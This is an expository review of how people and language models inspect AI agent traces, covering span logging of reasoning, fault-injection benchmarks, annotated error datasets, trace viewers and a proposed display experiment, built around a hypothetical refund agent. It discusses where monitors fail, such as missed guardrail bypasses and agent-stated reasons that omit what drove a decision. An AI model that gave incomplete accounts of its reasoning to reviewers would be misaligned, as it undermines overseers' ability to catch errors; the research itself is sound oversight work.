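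Automated tools may appear to handle omissions better than they do. About 16% of the faults in Wang's test set were skipped checks, and AgentTrace ranked the cause first in 94.3% of these cases. But Wang's procedure created each of these faults by altering the content of an existing step. If an agent never thought of a check, the trace may have no step for that check that a tool could rank.

Rejected alternatives are similarly hard to see. A list of available tools can show that the refund agent could have passed the case to staff, but only what the model wrote could be evidence of whether the agent considered this and decided against it.

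### Spans for plans and reasons

Several researchers have proposed recording an agent's plans and reasons as spans. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) sets out what developers should be able to observe about an agent. According to AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), whose logging tool *AgentTrace* shares a name with Wang's, the AgentOps system has a hierarchy of spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls. In the refund run, a planning span might contain "check the order, find the policy, decide", and a reasoning span might come just before the refund request. The reviewer could then go directly to the reasoning without opening four model calls with the same name.

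AlSayyad and colleagues' tool records three types of data. Operational records cover the agent program's function calls, contextual records cover its use of outside systems such as databases, and cognitive records cover the model's prompts, replies and reasoning. To create a record of the model's reasoning, the tool does the following:

1. It searches the model's reply for a marked section, such as text inside "thinking" tags or a field named "plan" or "reflection".
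2. If it finds one, it saves the text as a cognitive record with the model's name and token count.
3. It removes that section from the reply and passes the rest to the agent program.
4. If it finds nothing, it passes on the reply unchanged.

A run may lack a record of reasoning because the model wrote none, it used an unfamiliar format, or the provider withheld the text. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the tool's overhead as low, but they report no measurements of overhead or of how well the tool extracts reasoning or helps reviewers.

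The main objection to these labels is that they come from the agent under review. The survey by Wang and colleagues calls such evidence "declared" and ranks it as the weakest kind, below evidence recorded by the software that runs the agent and evidence inferred afterward by a person or model. Like the reasoning in Anthropic's hint tests, a label can omit what influenced the decision. If the third model call were labeled "reason: within the refund period", a reviewer in a hurry might accept that as an explanation, although it only repeats the mistake.

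Having another model write the labels avoids relying on the agent's own account, but the second model can read only the same text. It can report that the refund agent did not mention a second search, but not whether the agent considered one. The survey recommends setting a fixed standard for when evidence counts as support and reporting how often the judges agree. Agreement would show that the labels are consistent, though several models could easily miss the same things.

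Stated reasons are still useful when they count against the agent. If the model wrote "this page is superseded, but the customer is upset, so I will refund", the reviewer would have good reason to think it had noticed the problem. If it wrote nothing about the page's status, the reviewer could not tell whether it had noticed.

The shop could also require the agent to list, before any irreversible call, the alternatives it considered, so that the reviewer can read about the paths it did not take. This might also change what the agent does, since a model that has to write about searching again may decide to search again. That would probably be an improvement, but the reviewer would be learning about the new agent and would learn little about why the old one issued the refund.

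A viewer could show where each of these labels came from, as ExecWeave does for its inferred links. For the third model call, it would mark the duration and token counts as recorded by the program, the stated reason as the agent's account, and a label such as "did not consider a second search" as another model's interpretation.

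## What studies of agent trace review have found

Researchers have tested how well people and language models find faults in recorded agent runs. Most of those runs contained broken software or ended in failure, so few of the results concern decisions like the one in the refund run, which raised no error and could have led to the right outcome.

### Faults injected into working systems

A researcher who deliberately breaks one part of a working system knows the correct diagnosis in advance. Zhang, Li and colleagues used this method, called fault injection, on the five multi-agent applications that they recorded in Langfuse. They built their test, AgentChaosBench, in four steps:

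1. Run each application on five inputs with nothing broken.
2. Run the same inputs again with one of ten faults, such as a tool that returns an error, a response that arrives about 15 seconds late, or a task that goes to the wrong agent.
3. Compare each faulty trace with the normal trace for the same input, to confirm that the fault left its expected sign.
4. Remove every marker that reveals the fault and give the trace to a language model, which ranks the likeliest explanations from a list of the ten faults and "no fault".

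This produced 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones. The reviewers were four small Qwen models and the larger DeepSeek-v4-pro. The study did not test people or the leading models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek-v4-pro did best, ranking the correct fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. The table shows how often the correct fault was among a model's top three, out of 25 traces per fault. A random list of three would include it about seven times.

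| Injected fault | Where the evidence is | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Best of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Status | 24 | 25 |
| Call to another agent times out | Status | 23 | 23 |
| Slow tool | Duration | 11 | 11 |
| Slow reply from another agent | Duration, mixed with that agent's normal work | 7 | 13 |
| Same tool call repeated | Identical names and inputs | 2 | 12 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Name, for a reader who knows the right one | 3 | 5 |
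| Task goes to the wrong agent | Name, for a reader who knows the right one | 10 | 10 |
| Oversized response | Output size, compared with a normal run | 0 | 8 |
| Altered tool output | Text | 4 | 5 |
| Guardrail lets a forbidden request through | Policy and text | 1 | 1 |

The models found nearly all the faults that set an error status. They did much worse at finding slow tools and repeated calls, although the span data they received included durations and repeat counts.

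The guardrail fault is the most similar to the refund run. The span recorded "pass" for a request that the guardrail should have blocked, and the models usually answered that nothing was wrong. Only a reader who knew the policy and checked the request against it could find the fault. Giving a model the normal trace for comparison helped with faults that change a measurement, but not with this one. With the normal trace, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized oversized responses 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often.

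The models normally read a condensed trace with one line per span, showing its type, name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and the first few words of its output. This is close to what a waterfall displays. DeepSeek-v4-pro also read the full traces, including all the text. With these, it ranked the correct fault first slightly less often (21.6%) and cost about $16 instead of $2. This doesn't show that reviewers can do without the text, because most of the ten faults leave signs in fields that the condensed trace includes, while others, such as a superseded policy page, do not.

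A single answer from the model was also unreliable. When the team repeated the DeepSeek-v4-pro test, 48% of the model's first choices changed, although its overall accuracy stayed within about a point. These changes matter little when estimating how common a fault is, but a lot when reviewing one disputed refund.

Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately left out the agents' own mistakes. They kept the model and input the same in each pair of runs so that any difference came from the injected fault. A "normal" trace in their data therefore has no injected faults, but it may still contain unlabeled poor decisions by the small model that ran the agents.

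Injected faults are also cleaner than real ones. Each faulty trace had one fault, and when a fault left no sign, the team adjusted the injection until it did. Slow replies between agents were an exception. The team added about 15 seconds each time, but the measured difference from the normal run ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer because the other agent's own work varied in length. Real faults probably look more like these delays.

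The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues, which creates spans for messages between agents, can also inject faults. It can add delays, drop or shorten messages, and make tools return malformed output. The team tested only delays, running each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition. A one-second delay to the first model call lengthened the small two-agent system's runs by about 1.05 seconds on average, and ChatDev's by 48 seconds (the median was 14). The experiment measured how a known fault spreads. It did not test whether people could find the fault, which was named in the spans' attributes. The tool does not yet compare normal and faulty runs automatically, so users have to inspect the traces themselves.

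### Errors that people labeled in traces

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues at Patronus AI (2025), in *TRAIL*, studied errors that agents made on benchmark tasks. They recorded 148 traces as OpenTelemetry spans with OpenInference attributes. Some traces came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, and the rest from SWE-bench Lite, in which agents fix bugs in open-source software. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging read every model and tool span in order. For each error, they recorded the span's identifier, a category, the evidence, a description and the impact. They found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

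TRAIL has three main categories of error:

- System execution errors include timeouts, missing permissions and rate limits, where a service refuses a program that calls it too often.
- Reasoning errors include invented facts, misread tool results, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions.
- Planning and coordination errors include losing track of earlier information, repeating calls needlessly and drifting from the task.

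System execution errors were rare, while formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of the total. These proportions partly reflect the study's design, because the team tried to provoke errors by limiting the coding agent's output length and giving it prompts that forced it to explore.

Two of the examples show what the span data contributed. In one, a model provider refused a call because of a rate limit, and the evidence was the span's status message. In the other, the agent printed a tool's whole output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters, and the evidence was the agent's code and the instructions. A viewer that marks errors would highlight the first. Readers could use the span identifier to find where the second occurred, but they had to read the text to see the mistake. The refund decision would be an error like the second, either a misread tool result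 or an ignored instruction.

Annotating a GAIA trace took 30 minutes on average, and a SWE-bench trace took 40. With four rounds of checking, the totals were about 110 and 120 minutes. The GAIA traces averaged about eight spans, the same as the refund run, but they contained far more text, with a mean of nearly 290,000 tokens in raw form. The refund run would take much less time to read, so the number of rows in a waterfall is a poor guide to reviewing time. Even at five minutes each, a random sample of 500 refund runs would take about 42 hours to review.

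To measure agreement, the team had 63 traces reviewed again. The reviewers changed the labels on about 5.5% of the spans, which the team describes as high agreement. The figure is low partly because most spans contain no error and are easy to leave unchanged. If errors were as common in the reviewed spans as in the full set, the reviewers changed about one span for every six that contained errors. Many changes concerned invented facts and needless repetition, which require judgment to label. The reviewers also worked from existing labels, so two people labeling the same traces separately might agree less often.

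Deshpande and colleagues then asked eight language models to find the same errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it identified both the category and the location correctly for only 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Three of the models could not process the SWE-bench traces because they were too long, and scores were generally lower on longer traces. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

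Scores varied widely by type of error. The team used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses errors or reports false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67 at detecting when an agent misread tool results and 0.70 at detecting when it drifted from the task, but nearly every model scored zero at detecting when an agent lost track of earlier information. A 2025 model that had the text could therefore answer some questions about an agent's judgment.

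The annotators also rated each run from 1 to 5 on how well the agent had planned, which is close to what a reviewer would ask. On GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the annotators' ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's only 0.15, although Gemini was better at finding errors. This matters for systems such as Wang and colleagues' auditing engine, in which a language model scores an agent's reasoning, tool use and safety from its trace. A shop that wanted such scores for refunds would first have to compare them with its own staff's judgments.

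### Which step caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. The runs are conversation logs with no span times or statuses. For each failure, annotators named the responsible agent and the step at which it made the "decisive error". In simplified notation, the mistake that agent i made at step t is decisive if

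Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0

where Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Under this definition, whether an error is decisive depends on the outcome, so a decisive error is not the same as an unsound decision. With a 90-day limit, the refund run would have no decisive error, but its third model call would still be unsound. With the 30-day limit, a better search query in the second model call might have returned the current page and prevented the refund. An annotator who considered the query a mistake would have to mark the second call as the decisive error, because it came first. But the agent had no reason to expect the search to return an old page, and it didn't make its unsound decision until the third call.

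Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these cases until they agreed, and checked one another's remaining work. The task was difficult partly because the annotators had to visit websites to tell whether a page lacked the information a web-browsing agent needed or the agent missed it. TRAIL's annotators did not check anything outside the trace. A reviewer judging soundness usually needs only the page as the agent saw it, but someone explaining a failure may also need the website itself.

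Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o review the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. The table averages the results across the dataset's two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
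| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

GPT-4o, now an old model, was clearly better than chance at naming the agent responsible for an error, but barely better at naming the step where it occurred. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method found the right step in close to 0% of cases. On logs from Magentic-One, a system of five agents designed by hand, GPT-4o came within five steps of the error 43% of the time when it read the whole log, which could give a human reviewer a place to start.

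Knowing the correct answer to the task usually helped. On the automatically generated systems, for example, the one-step-at-a-time method named the right agent 35% of the time with the answer and 26% without it. Reviewers of live runs often don't have the answer. When they do, the answer can reveal a real error, but it can also lead them to condemn a reasonable decision, as in Baron and Hershey's experiment.

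### Developers reading failed runs

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five Microsoft developers about how they debugged teams of agents. The developers saved all the agents' messages to one text file and read it afterward. A single task could produce 50 to 100 or more messages, and the developers found it hard to see where a run had gone wrong.

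AGDebugger lists the messages from an agent run and also draws them as a column of colored rectangles. A user can return to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from that point. The researchers who built it tested it on two failed web-research runs by Magentic-One. One run had 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the other had 90 messages and 7,230 words.

In the first part of the study, six people had 15 minutes to explain each failure. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version for the other. The reduced version had no column of rectangles and didn't let them edit and rerun messages. Participants described the errors equally well with both versions. With AGDebugger, they spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could change a message and see what happened next.

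In one run, the agents had to find a baseball player's statistics. Participants found that the browsing agent misread a table, that the coordinating agent gave it vague instructions, and that the agents tended to report a famous player instead of the right one. Misreading the table is a failure to carry out a step, while the other two problems are closer to poor judgment. Participants found all three by reading messages, without using span times or statuses.

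In the second part, eight other people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the correct answer. Two succeeded. They mostly gave more specific instructions, simplified a request or changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5 and the column of rectangles at 4.1.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them software engineers. Most reviewed a run after it ended, though some watched the steps of a risky or ambiguous task as they happened. They distrusted summaries written by the agent and wanted records of what it had done. They also complained that logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, without connecting them to a cause. The engineers who used service traces had similar complaints, but these interviews also covered plans and decisions.

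### Who did the reviewing, and what they already knew

Nearly all the runs in these studies had failed or contained an error. Who&When contains only failed runs, 144 of TRAIL's 148 traces had at least one error, and AGDebugger's participants received both the wrong answer and the right one. A reviewer of refunds sees mostly sound runs and does not know in advance which ones have problems.

False alarms therefore matter much more in practice than in most of these tests. AgentChaosBench is the exception because it includes 25 normal runs, of which DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly recognized 22. That is a false alarm rate of 12%, though 25 runs are too few for a precise estimate. If 200 of the shop's 10,000 daily runs were unsound, and an automatic reviewer flagged all of them along with 12% of the sound runs, staff would receive 1,376 flagged runs a day, and only about one in seven would be unsound.

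The participants and annotators were mainly engineers, researchers and graduate students. The person who approves refunds at a shop knows the policy, the customers and the usual exceptions, but may never have seen a trace. They might notice the word "superseded" sooner than a developer, or be unable to find the page in the viewer. These studies give no evidence about which is more likely.

The models' scores do not show how well a person would review the same traces. A model's errors may come from the length of the input or from unfamiliar data formats, which would affect a person differently. A person can also get tired or skip a step that looks routine. TRAIL and Who&When use people's labels as the answer key. They measured how often models matched those labels and, to some extent, how often people agreed with one another, but not how often a person working alone for a few minutes would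 be right.

### Comparisons of one display with another

None of these studies compares a span tree or waterfall with a transcript, summary or graph for judging whether an agent's decisions were sound. Both versions of AGDebugger that were tested listed the messages, so the test cannot show whether a message list is better than a span tree.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared the AgentGUI viewer with the standard viewer of Hermes, an open-source agent. AgentGUI is a program for watching and directing long-running agents. It has a feed that separates reasoning, tool requests and results, a timeline of how long each activity took, and separate tabs for commands and files. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one recorded run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run in the Hermes viewer. Half started with AgentGUI, and everyone had five minutes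 to explore each viewer and received hints about where to look.

With AgentGUI, participants averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the Hermes viewer. One participant's score of 50% with Hermes explains part of the difference in accuracy. The gain in speed was statistically significant for questions about how the agent spent its time and about the files it produced. Zhao and colleagues describe their participants as a small and rather similar group.

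These results are good evidence that the design of a trace viewer can make facts quicker to find. The questions covered the agent's general activity, time, files, commands and debugging. Comparable questions about the refund run would be "Which tool took the longest?" or "What did the policy search return?" A reviewer has to answer the second question, but also has to decide whether the page it returned justified the refund. Because AgentGUI differs from the Hermes viewer in several ways, the study cannot show how much the timeline contributed.

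Yan and colleagues also built VibeTrace, a viewer that shows a coding agent's run as a structured, interactive trace. They report that people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with conventional logs in a controlled comparison. Of the comparisons, this one comes closest to testing a structured trace against plain text. But a diagnosis of a code error is easier to check than a judgment about a decision, because the code either works or does not.

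*ReTrace* (2025) describes a comparison in which each participant used the raw text of a model's reasoning and two visualizations of it, one of them a timeline. The study was designed to measure understanding, workload and whether people's trust in the model's answers was well founded. Reasoning traces don't contain tool calls or outside documents such as policy pages, so results for them would not settle how well these views work for agent traces. The trust measure would apply well to agents, since a reviewer who approves an unsound refund has trusted the agent too much.

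### An experiment that would compare displays

A suitable experiment would vary the soundness of the decision and its outcome separately. Otherwise, reviewers could score well just by noticing which runs ended badly. The refund run shows how to construct the four combinations:

| | The refund was owed | The refund was not owed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | The search returned the current page, which allowed the refund | The search returned an old page with nothing to show that it was out of date |
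| Unsound decision | The page was marked "superseded", but the current policy also allowed the refund | The page was marked "superseded", and the current policy did not allow the refund |

The researchers would need similar sets from other kinds of work. Some should come from real runs, because the flaw in an edited run may be unnaturally obvious. Several people who know the work would label each step without seeing the outcome or each other's labels. The researchers should report the cases where the labelers disagree separately, since removing them would make the task look easier than it is.

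Each reviewer would then judge different runs in four displays:

- a waterfall with the text in a side panel
- a transcript in time order
- a transcript with a summary written by a model
- a graph of steps with the text in a side panel

All four displays would contain the same recorded text and differ only in its arrangement and the summary. Reviewers would see the displays in different orders, and nobody would see the same run twice. For each run, the reviewer would say whether every step was justified, identify the first one that was not, and rate their confidence. The reviewers should include people who approve such actions in their jobs, with a separate group of developers for comparison. Showing the outcome for only half of the runs would show whether reviewers rely on the outcome more with some displays than with others.

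The share of correct answers is not enough to compare displays, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every unsound run. Psychologists often use a measure of sensitivity instead:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of unsound runs that reviewers reject, F is the share of sound runs they reject, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose reviewers with the waterfall rejected 80% of the unsound runs and 30% of the sound ones, while reviewers with the transcript rejected 70% and 10%. Then d′ would be about 1.4 for the waterfall and 1.8 for the transcript. Reviewers with the transcript would be better at telling sound runs from unsound ones, although they caught fewer of the unsound runs.

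The experiment would need many more people than the studies above. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85% would require about 250 judgments per display, or about 62 reviewers if each judged four runs in each display (16 runs in total). This is a rough minimum, because judgments from the same person or about the same run are not fully independent.

Half of the runs should be short, like the refund run, and half should have hundreds of steps. The transcript would probably work better on short runs, since a reviewer can read all of it. On long runs, a waterfall might help reviewers find the few steps that matter, especially if it marked irreversible calls. Combining the two might therefore work better than using either alone.
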